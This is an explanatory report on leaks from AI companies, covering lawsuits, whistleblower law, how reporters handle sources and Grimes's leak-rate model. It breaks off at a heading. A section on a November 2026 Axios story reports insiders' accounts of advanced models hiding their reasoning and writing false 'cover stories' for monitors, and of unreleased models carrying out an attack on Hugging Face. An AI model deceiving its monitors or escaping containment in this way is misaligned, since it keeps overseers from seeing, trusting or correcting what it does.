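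Most other cases of this kind rest on allegations. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had accused its former employees but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that staff had taken secrets to a new employer. A complaint contains only one side's account, and trade secret cases often take years to reach a verdict.

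Someone's motive for taking files is hard to prove even when the copying is certain. A departing engineer may want to impress a new employer or to keep examples of their own work. If the engineer remembers the secret instead of copying files, there may be no evidence, so people probably take secrets to help their careers more often than court cases suggest.

### The disgruntled leaker

An employee who gives a confidential document to a researcher or a reporter may not want to hurt the company, though many people imagine leakers as angry employees who do. The intent to harm is clearer in sabotage, such as deleting a company's files. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University found that revenge was at least part of the motive in most of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their employers' computer systems.

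A 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people, found that personal characteristics were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually did. An employer that tried to predict its next whistleblower from such characteristics would therefore often be wrong. An Ethics Resource Center survey of American workers, published in 2012, found that fewer than one in five of those who reported misconduct ever went outside the company, and most of those who did had tried to report it inside first. These studies cover people who reported wrongdoing, so they offer little evidence about someone who leaks a product plan to a friend.

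None of the AI cases described here shows that grievance was the motive. Aschenbrenner had quarrelled with OpenAI's leaders about security, but sending a cleaned-up document on safety to a few researchers would have been a poor way to take revenge. Korbak and colleagues called OpenAI's work with outside auditors one of their proudest achievements there. However, they wrote this after they were dismissed, when they had a reason to appear loyal.

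Grievance and principle can be hard to separate. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern its reporter had seen at several technology companies. A company sets up a safety or ethics team, its executives lose interest, and the team gradually loses its funding. Some of the team's idealistic members then speak to a reporter or sign an open letter. Someone in that position could be both angry about losing influence and worried about the product, and may not know which feeling matters more.

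The public record of leakers' motives is biased. People who leak out of conscience often want to explain themselves, while people who leak for money or revenge have a reason to stay silent or claim a better motive. Companies have an incentive to accuse leakers of misconduct, because this makes critics easier to dismiss.

### When the law protects a disclosure

A good motive does not make a disclosure legal. Whistleblower laws depend mainly on what the information reveals and who receives it.

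The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who argue for stronger protection in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal laws cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. A dangerous AI model may not violate any law. But since 2016, federal trade secret law has allowed people to give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

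The table compares two sets of rules written or extended for AI with the main American proposal.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who may be told | What may be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a safety colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for AI developers |
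| EU whistleblower directive | In force; covers violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances | A violation of the AI Act or of other EU laws on the directive's list |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in the US Congress | A regulator, law enforcement, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act | A security lapse, a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal properly with a substantial and specific danger |

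SB 53 has the highest threshold, a "catastrophic risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks a model might lead ten users to injure themselves would not meet this test, though employees can report violations of SB 53's other rules regardless of the danger. These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who sees an alarming test result would have to rely on other laws.

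The EU directive covers violations of the law rather than dangers, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who believes that a developer has ignored such a risk can therefore report a possible violation. The directive is also the only one of the three that protects some people who go to the press. They must normally have reported to a public authority first and received no adequate response within the time limit, usually three months. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem.

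The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect former employees and contractors as well as current staff. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law; a reasonable belief would be enough. If they report a danger to public safety, public health or national security, however, the bill also requires them to reasonably believe that someone has failed to respond to it properly. Someone who won a case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract, including a restrictive exit agreement, could take these rights away.

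Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It went to a committee the same day, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no further action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, so the protections have a better chance of becoming law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) described versions of the defence bill that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by mid-October. The final text was still unsettled on 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering whether to add chip export controls.

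Even if Congress passed these protections, they would cover only part of what OpenAI's researchers did. Aschenbrenner's security memo fits the bill's terms well, because it described a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI and he gave it to people he could reasonably expect to act on it. He would have to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The bill would not protect the document he sent to outside researchers, because they are not on its list of permitted recipients. METR is not on the list either, so Korbak would have to show that OpenAI had authorised his conversations. Neither the bill nor SB 53 would protect an insider who talked to a reporter for Axios's November 2026 report on unreleased models.

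### Leaking when internal channels fail

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued for a wider right to speak in their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat published the text. They noted that AI companies know far more than the public about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share this with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allow employees to raise a concern only with the company, which may be ignoring it.

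The signers accepted that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous channel to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. Where no such channel exists, they wanted employees to be free to tell the public. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that his warnings were correct.

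Supporters of the Senate bill also cite employees' firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public, as Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation did in a press release from the Office of Senator Coons (2025). But that knowledge can be incomplete. Suppose a tester finds that a model helps with a cyberattack in 3 of 100 attempts. Another team may already have built a filter that blocks all three, but under a need-to-know rule the tester might never hear about it. Such rules limit what any one person can leak, but they also make a well-meaning leaker more likely to be wrong. If many people see the same result, the most alarmed person is the most likely to speak, whether or not the alarm is justified. A company can reduce this problem by telling staff what happened to their reports, and an employee who asks and gets no answer has a stronger case for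 taking the concern outside the company.

The more detail an insider publishes, the easier it is for the public to judge the danger and for others to misuse the information. If Aschenbrenner had published his security memo, he would have shown foreign spies where OpenAI's defences were weak. A regulator could have read the same memo and demanded repairs without that risk. The 2024 signers kept their public warning general, which made it hard to check, and Platformer noted how few specifics they gave. Insiders therefore have good reason to give the full evidence to an authority first and tell the public only as much as the warning needs.

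A leak about safety can also set back safety work. Korbak and colleagues wrote that The Information's article on Astra "undermined our own work" to get companies to agree to limits on models that people cannot monitor. They did not explain how, but companies may bargain less openly once their plans are in the news. Nobody has publicly identified the source, who may have wanted the same limits.

Leaks can make a company trust its staff and outside auditors less. If it then tells fewer people about a model's problems, fewer people can notice that something is wrong. The company can do the same damage by suddenly punishing people under rules they don't understand. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to limit METR's access. OpenAI said it would keep working with outside evaluators. If its employees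 come to believe that talking to an approved auditor is as dangerous as talking to a reporter, some with serious concerns may choose the reporter, who can keep their names secret.

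## How do journalists handle leaks, and how accurate are their reports?

An insider who leaks to a reporter needs the reporter to keep their name out of the story, so readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of someone they can't identify. News organisations publish rules for handling both problems. In the best-known leaks about AI companies, reporters were usually right that a project existed but less reliable about its release date.

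### From a tip to a published story

According to Poynter, Business Insider co-founder Henry Blodget said he granted anonymity "to any source at any time for any reason" because very few people at a company have permission to talk to the press. Other newsrooms are stricter. The Associated Press allows an unnamed source only if the source is reliable and in a position to know, the information is vital to the story, and the reporter can't get it any other way. The source must also be providing information, not opinion or speculation.

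Protecting a source usually involves more people than the reporter. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, a source's agreement is with the agency, and a supervisor with a legitimate editorial reason can ask who the source is. Poynter (2016) reported that The New York Times had begun requiring an editor to know the identity of every unnamed source before publication. This gives a second person the chance to doubt the source, but also adds one more person who could reveal the name.

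Reporters have to decide how precisely to describe a source. The Associated Press wants descriptions to be as specific as possible and to include the source's motive when relevant. Citing "a member of the team that tested the model" shows readers that the source was well placed to know, but it may also leave the company with only eight people to question. "A person familiar with the matter" is safer for the source but gives readers almost no information about them.

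Reporters check a claim by looking for other people who know about it. Reuters tells its staff to weigh a source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. It runs a story from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases and with special approval. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one independent source. Suppose each source is wrong one time in five. If three sources learned something separately, the chance all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all heard it from the same colleague, the chance is still 20%. Reporters therefore need to ask each source how they learned the information.

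Documents are useful evidence, but AI has made them easier to forge. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company that cheated its customers. Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user to check the story, as he describes in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The user sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and some internal documents, all of them fake, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026).

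Google's Gemini model detected an invisible watermark in the badge image, which Google adds to images made with its AI tools. Another reporter, Alex Shultz, questioned the user about a supposed Uber document, and the user deleted their Signal account, according to techyes' *Viral reddit delivery app ai scam* (2026). The watermark test would have missed an image from a tool that doesn't add the mark, but Shultz's questions would have worked on any forgery that its maker couldn't explain.

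Before publishing, a reporter normally asks the company for comment, though neither Reuters nor The Verge lets a company review the story. The request gives the company a chance to correct mistakes, and its answer can be evidence, as when Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model described in the leaked Mythos draft. But the request also warns the company that someone has talked, so it can start looking for the source or rush out its own announcement.

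Finally, reporters decide how much to print. They may leave out details that would identify the source or help someone misuse a model, as well as details that nobody could confirm. Many reporters describe a leaked document instead of reproducing it, which is safer if the company gave each reader a marked copy, because the exact wording could reveal whose copy it was. The Associated Press expects a reporter whose story depends on leaked documents to explain, as far as possible, how the documents were obtained.

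Specialist newsletters sometimes publish the whole document, as SemiAnalysis did with Luke Sernau's memo at Google. Readers can then see each claim in context and look for signs of forgery, which they can't do with a newspaper's summary, but competitors get the whole text too. A newsletter with one or two writers may have no editor to question a source's story, so its readers rely more on the writer's track record.

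### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". They said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

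Axios published no documents or test results with the story. Its two dozen sources are still enough to establish that the debate exists, since they are unlikely to have all invented the same argument. They are weaker evidence that "many" people share the fear. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 staff in mid-2025, so even if every source had worked there, they would have been about 1% of its employees. The sources also described their colleagues' views, but worried people tend to talk to each other and may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Only something like a staff survey could show how common the fear is.

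The technical claims need a different kind of evidence. A source can sincerely call a model impossible to control after seeing, or only hearing about, one alarming test. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know what the model did, how often it did it and which safeguards were on. Mills quoted one researcher who expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". The Associated Press, which has a rule against anonymous opinion, would probably not have printed that prediction, but Axios had a reasonable case for doing so because its story was about what employees believe.

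Some of the background doesn't depend on unnamed sources. Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The companies therefore do have stronger models than the public can use, and have not always contained them.

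In the replies that Axios printed, neither company disputed the story's main claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of a recent model to allow for more security. These replies make it less likely that the story was badly wrong, but they don't confirm it, since a spokesperson can't know what thousands of colleagues privately think.

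Other outlets soon exaggerated the story. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) attributed the warning to more than two dozen employees of the two companies. Mills had never said that all her sources were employees, and she described some of the people she spoke to as outside the companies. The Novara headline also dropped the researcher's condition, "if we continue", and said the outcome would happen soon. Its subheading attributed the view that executives were out of touch with the risks to 24 sources, while Mills had attributed it only to "multiple" employees. Even Axios's own headline called the models too powerful to "ever" release, although some of its sources thought the problem was fixable. With stories like this, it is worth checking the original article to see exactly who said what.

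### Comparing leaks with what happened later

The five claims in the table below are well known, and later events tested at least part of each one except the letter about Q*. They are a chosen sample, so they can't give an accuracy rate for leaks in general. The sample leaves out forgotten reports and reports about projects that a company quietly cancelled, which may have been accurate when published.

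| Claim | Published by | Outcome | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in a design with 16 "experts" | SemiAnalysis, July 2023 | Partly supported: Nvidia's chief executive later gave the same size | The number of experts and the other details |
| OpenAI researchers warned the board in a letter about a dangerous discovery | Reuters, November 2023 | Doubtful: people familiar with the board's thinking said it received no letter | Whether anyone wrote one |
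| OpenAI was developing better reasoning and "deep research" under the name Strawberry | Reuters, July 2024 | Correct: OpenAI released o1 that September and Deep Research in February 2025 | How closely the method resembled STaR |
| OpenAI planned to release a model called Orion by December | The Verge, October 2024 | Right about the name, wrong about the date: it came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 | Whether OpenAI ever planned a December release |
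| Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model with exceptional cyber skills, and would offer it to selected organisations first | Fortune, March 2026 | Correct about the model and the limited release | How it compared with rivals' unreleased models |

Patel and Wong published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* on 10 July 2023. They credited "many sources" but did not say whether any worked at OpenAI. Most of the details were available only to paying subscribers. By the next day someone had leaked them on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

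The leaked text described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. GPT-4 supposedly had 16 experts, with about 111 billion parameters each, and used two at a time. Sixteen times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

Patel and Wong also gave a technical reason to believe that GPT-4 used only part of its network at a time. To write one token, a conventional model has to load every parameter from memory, which comes to 2 terabytes for a model with 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Patel and Wong wanted about 33 tokens per second for a live assistant, which would require loading 67 terabytes per second. They calculated that even eight of Nvidia's newest chips could not reach that speed, yet OpenAI was running GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips. The argument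 is good, but it assumes that GPT-4 was that large, and Patel and Wong relied on their sources for its size.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed any of the figures. In March 2023, the news site Semafor had reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The programmer George Hotz had already shared much of what SemiAnalysis reported, though he could have had the same source. In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. He may have known the real number because Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, or he may have repeated the number already circulating.

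In October 2024, Kylie Robison of The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December and that Microsoft was preparing to host it as early as November. On X, Altman called the report "fake news out of control" and "random fantasy". Digital Trends (2024) noted that he named no specific mistake in his first reply. The next day, a spokesperson told The Verge that OpenAI would not release a model code-named Orion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024).

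Altman confirmed the name on 12 February 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI would next release "GPT-4.5, the model we called Orion internally" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Thompson records that it came out on 27 February, about two months after the date in The Verge's report. The Verge's sources may have been wrong about December. But Metz reported in *OpenAI plans to release new GPT-4.5 model in coming weeks, says Altman* that OpenAI had run into problems developing the model in 2024. The Verge could therefore have described a real plan that later slipped, or one that OpenAI had already dropped when the story ran.

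The Verge probably got the project's name and purpose right but its release date wrong because names and purposes seldom change between the leak and the release, while a release date is only a plan. In this small sample, the reports based on internal documents, on Strawberry and Mythos, were also more accurate than those based only on what people said. But a genuine document only proves that someone at the company wrote it, not that its claims are true. The Mythos draft, for example, contained Anthropic's opinion of its own model.

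### Leaks that serve the company

Companies sometimes give reporters information on condition that the story doesn't name them as the source. Readers may not be able to tell such an authorised disclosure from a leak. The Verge changed its rules in 2021 because of such requests. *On “On Background”* (Tsai, 2021) quotes its editor, Nilay Patel, complaining that technology companies' press officers made these requests to avoid accountability and "control the narratives". One had emailed a link to the company's own website "on background", meaning the reporter should not name the sender.

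The Verge now promises in its *Ethics Statement* never to call a press officer "a source familiar". It may write "company spokesperson" instead of a name, but only if both sides agree first. WIRED adopted a public policy on background information for similar reasons, according to Editor & Publisher's *WIRED publishes ‘on background’ policy to make its editorial standards clearer*. At a publication without such a rule, "a person familiar with the company's thinking" could be someone whose job is to promote the company.

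An executive can also hint at a secret in public. Before the Orion story, Altman posted that he was "excited for the winter constellations to rise soon", and The Decoder noted that Orion is one of them. If he meant the model, the post built interest in it without committing OpenAI to anything, and he could still call the later report a fantasy.

Other sources speak for one side of an argument inside the company. Some of the people who talked to Axios may have wanted to make it harder for executives to release the new models. That wouldn't make their account false, but people on the other side might have described the same tests differently. There is no public evidence that either company arranged the story, though "too powerful to release" could be good advertising. A press office would also be unlikely to plant the complaint that its executives were out of touch.

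A reader can start by asking who would want each detail published. A company has a reason to spread the claim that it is close to a breakthrough, even if the claim is exaggerated, because it may impress investors and recruits. A report that a model failed its safety tests is less likely to come from the company's press office, though a rival or an unhappy team could have its own reasons to spread it. A flattering story deserves more suspicion if it appears just before a launch or a share sale, especially if several outlets publish nearly the same account on the same day. None of these signs proves that a company was behind a story.

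### Can a company sue the publisher?

In the United States, a publisher is in a fairly strong legal position if someone else took the material and it matters to the public. The main case is Bartnicki v. Vopper, which the Supreme Court decided in 2001. An unknown person had illegally recorded a phone call in which a teachers' union leader talked about blowing off people's front porches. A radio host who had no part in recording the call aired it. The court ruled that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, even though the host had reason to know that the recording was illegal.

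The protection weakens if a reporter helps to obtain the material unlawfully. *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained*, by Clary, Griffin and colleagues, says that courts mostly distinguish between asking for documents that someone has already stolen, which is usually protected, and asking someone to steal them. In one case, an appeals court held that a television station could be liable because its reporter had advised a source on how to make illegal recordings. But *Hacks, Leaks, and Data Dumps* (Ugland and Mazzeo, 2021) examined every case that had applied Bartnicki in twenty years and found courts divided on nearly every aspect of that ruling.

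Trade secrets are one of the biggest gaps in the law, because the Supreme Court expressly left them undecided. Two cases in the Digital Media Law Project's *Publishing Trade Secrets* suggest how a court might treat a leak from an AI company. In 1999 a federal court refused to order a blogger to take down internal Ford documents, although it thought he had probably broken Michigan's trade secrets law. A company that is refused such an order can still sue for damages. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not rule out an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the code was purely technical and not a matter of public concern.

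Whether an AI model is safe is clearly a matter of public concern, so the Axios report would have a strong defence. A newsletter that printed a complete training recipe would take a much bigger legal risk, particularly in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The risk is even greater for a writer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, because the First Amendment generally doesn't release people from their own promises of secrecy.

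## How does the number of people who know a secret affect how long it lasts?

Anyone who knows a secret could leak it, so a secret tends to leak sooner when more people know it. In the simplest mathematical model, doubling the number of people who know halves the median time to disclosure, the time by which the secret has a 50% chance of having leaked. To estimate that time in months or years, a company also needs the per-person leak rate, the chance that one person discloses the secret in a given year. Estimates of that rate from known cases differ by a factor of several thousand, partly because the number of people who knew each secret is unknown.

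### From one person to a whole circle

Suppose 200 people know a training method, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999^200, or about 82%, over one year and 0.999^400, or about 67%, over two years.

In general, N people with a yearly leak rate of p all keep quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly exp(−p), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that the secret has leaked by time t is therefore:

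1 − exp(−Npt)

The product Np is the hazard rate, the rate at which a secret leaks at a given moment if it has not leaked already. In the example it is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 per year. Setting the chance of a leak to one half and solving for t gives the median time to a leak, ln 2/(Np), which is about 3.5 years for 200 people and 1.7 years for 400. Doubling p would also halve the median, so making each person half as likely to talk extends it as much as telling half as many people.

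Individual secrets can leak much sooner or later than the median. About one in twenty secrets like this one would leak within three months, and another one in twenty would last fifteen years or more. So one long-lived secret is only weak evidence that its keepers were unusually discreet. In this model, a secret that the 200 people have kept for ten years has the same 18% chance of leaking in the eleventh year as it had in the first.

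When the number of people who know a secret changes, the total number of person-years replaces Nt. If 20 people know a secret for a year and 200 know it for the next, that makes 220 person-years, the same risk as 110 people over two years. If OpenAI's growth from 1,000 to 3,000 people had taken exactly a year at a steady pace, a document open to all staff would have built up about 2,000 person-years, twice the estimate based on the first day's head count. People who leave the company should usually stay in the count, because they still remember what they read.

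### Grimes's three scandals

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from research on conspiracy theories. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that hundreds of thousands of people could not have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. Grimes, a physicist who was doing cancer research at Oxford, assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. He then estimated p from three American scandals:

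- PRISM was an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory used unreliable tests that helped convict innocent people. One of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, exposed this in 1998.

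| Case | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes got these figures by assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, the simple model gives 0.693/(30,000 × 6), or 0.00000385. His figure is slightly higher because he used a different hazard rate.

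Grimes called his estimates lower bounds, but the true p could be lower than his figure, even if he had counted the right number of people. Half of all secrets leak before their median time, so the NSA's may have leaked early by chance.

He took the lowest value, about four in a million, and applied it to popular conspiracy theories. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure after 3.68 years. A conspiracy to hide supposed dangers of vaccines, involving only the 22,000 staff of two public health bodies, would take nearly 35 years to reach the same chance. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members.

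At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by a small group is very unlikely to get out. Ross calculated in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that it would take about 7,327 years for a secret shared by 100 conspirators to reach a 95% chance of exposure. At that rate, OpenAI could have told a secret to all 3,000 of its staff in mid-2025 and had an even chance of keeping it for 56 years. But in July 2024, news of what OpenAI's leaders had told a company-wide meeting reached Bloomberg within days, so Grimes's lowest rate is far too low for that kind of information.

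### The mistake Grimes corrected

Grimes also modelled conspiracies whose members die or disappear, but his formula for them was wrong. He multiplied the total time elapsed by the hazard rate at the end of that time, as if the group had always been as small as it was by then. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret, p is 0.000005, and half of the remaining members disappear every ten years. His curve for the chance of exposure rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell.

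The chance that a secret has already leaked can't go down over time. Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared its curves, which showed this chance falling, to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes agreed that the formula worked only if the number of people who knew the secret stayed constant.

*Correction* (Grimes, March 2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the hazard rate over the secret's life. With this change, the chance of exposure in the example is about 20% after 14 years and levels off at about 30%. Grimes's main results did not change, because he had calculated them for circles of constant size.

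Some readers thought this left the paper with very little value. In the discussion that nmrqip had started, Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published a method in 1972 for handling risks that change over time. Martin Robbins, a journalist, compared the paper to a law of gravity that its inventor had tested only from heights of up to one metre. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that old mathematics can be valuable in a new field and that three estimates of p were better than none. That is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the paper's value depend on those three estimates, one of which is about 60 times higher than the other two.

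### The mistake that remains

The correction left another error in place. Grimes set the hazard rate at 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the chance that at least one of N people leaks within a year. The rate should be the expected number of leaks in a year, Np. The two are close when few people know the secret. For the 200 people in the first example, the chance is 0.18 and the expected number is 0.20. The gap widens as N grows, because a probability can't exceed 1. For NASA's 411,000 employees, Grimes used 0.81 instead of 1.68.

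If NASA's employees have an 81% chance of leaking the secret within a year, the formula should give 81% when t is one year, but it gives 56%.

In Grimes's model, with time measured in years, the hazard rate cannot exceed one per year. So even a secret that everyone on Earth knows has at most an 8% chance of leaking in its first month (1 − exp(−1/12)) and cannot reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. This is why Grimes's results for the four largest groups all lie between 3.15 and 3.70 years, though the groups range from about 405,000 people to more than 700,000. With a hazard rate of Np, the moon-landing hoax would reach 95% in less than two years and the hidden cancer cure in about one.

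The Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel noticed this error within a week of publication. Its article *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) gave the correct formula in a footnote and added that the error barely affected the three scandals, where Np was small, but that very large conspiracies would leak even sooner than Grimes predicted.

Five years later, Grimes (2021) used the same formula for the hazard rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, but measured time in weeks instead of years. He divided his old leak rate by about 52 and applied it to the 2,125,673 telecoms workers who would have had to hide a link between 5G and the virus, which gave a median of 5 weeks. If he had kept to years, the median would have been about 36 weeks, seven times longer, although the unit of time should not affect how long a secret lasts. A hazard rate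 of Np gives a median of a little over 4 weeks in either unit.

The change of unit also explains why the two papers give such different exposure times. In the 2016 paper, a conspiracy of 714,000 drug company employees takes about 165 weeks to reach a 95% chance of exposure, while in the 2021 paper a conspiracy of 886,640 takes only 45. With the hazard rate corrected, the times are about 53 and 44 weeks, and the larger number of people in the 2021 paper explains the remaining difference.

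The 2021 paper did add a useful example of a secret shared by a growing number of people. If only the roughly 53,000 staff of public health bodies knew it, the secret would last a median of 171 weeks. Adding the scientists who published research on COVID-19, whose number rose quickly every week, cut the median to 50 weeks.

The error doesn't weaken Grimes's argument, because it makes large conspiracies look more durable than they would be. It is more serious for an AI company, whose secrets may only have to last until a launch a few months away. Over such a short period, a formula that caps the risk of a leak in the first month at 8% could make a secret look safe even when a very large number of people know it.

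### What do these leak rates measure?

Even with the right formula, the answer is accurate only if p is, and p depends on how many people knew. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called Grimes's head counts guesswork. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the program. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service rather than the number in the small division that ran the study.

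Grimes deliberately used high estimates of how many people knew each secret. A higher estimate gives a lower p, the yearly chance that any one person leaks, and he wanted his assumptions to favour the conspiracy theories he went on to reject. That suits his purpose, but a company needs a realistic rate. If 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be about 0.0004, a hundred times his figure. In the FBI case, he noted that only 28 examiners had worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Counting only them gives a p of about 0.004, although Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair.

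How long a secret lasted is also uncertain. Grimes counted the FBI case from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Counting from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would have made p about ten times lower.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes the same objection to the predictions. If a few scientists at one drug company found a cure for cancer and their managers suppressed it, most of that company's staff would never know, let alone the staff of seven competitors. Grimes argued in 2021 that a small group could not fool other scientists for long, because researchers check each other's work. Even if this holds for medicine, it doesn't apply to an AI company's training method. The method works, so the people who know it don't have to deceive anyone, and a need-to-know rule can keep their number small.

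All three of Grimes's secrets also came out, which probably makes p look too high. Ross argued that other secrets may have lasted because their keepers faced harsher penalties or chose members more carefully. Grimes accepted that this bias was possible but thought his other cautious choices outweighed it. The inflated head counts make p look too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Measuring the bias from using only leaked secrets would require a list of secrets that never leaked, which nobody has.

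Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret is also doubtful. Hagen pointed out that AT&T technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, seven years before Snowden's leaks. Congress got involved, but little changed. Buxtun also tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. The estimates of p therefore measure how often insiders convinced the public, which is less often than they talked. Leaks that don't convince the public still matter to a company protecting a training recipe, because a competitor who receives the recipe can test it without waiting for a newspaper to confirm that it is real.

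Dentith (2019) objected in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst, who exposed these scandals, were not conspirators. Each had discovered what other people were doing. This is a problem for a theory about conspirators revealing their own secrets. It matters less for company secrets, because anyone with access to a secret can leak it, whether or not they helped create it.

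The model also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. Ross doubted this, since powerful members of a conspiracy can frighten the others into silence. Fear can also silence people in a company. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A crisis can instead make many people talk in the same week, as may have happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. A single value of p is at best an average over quiet and turbulent periods.

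### A leak rate from Google's memo

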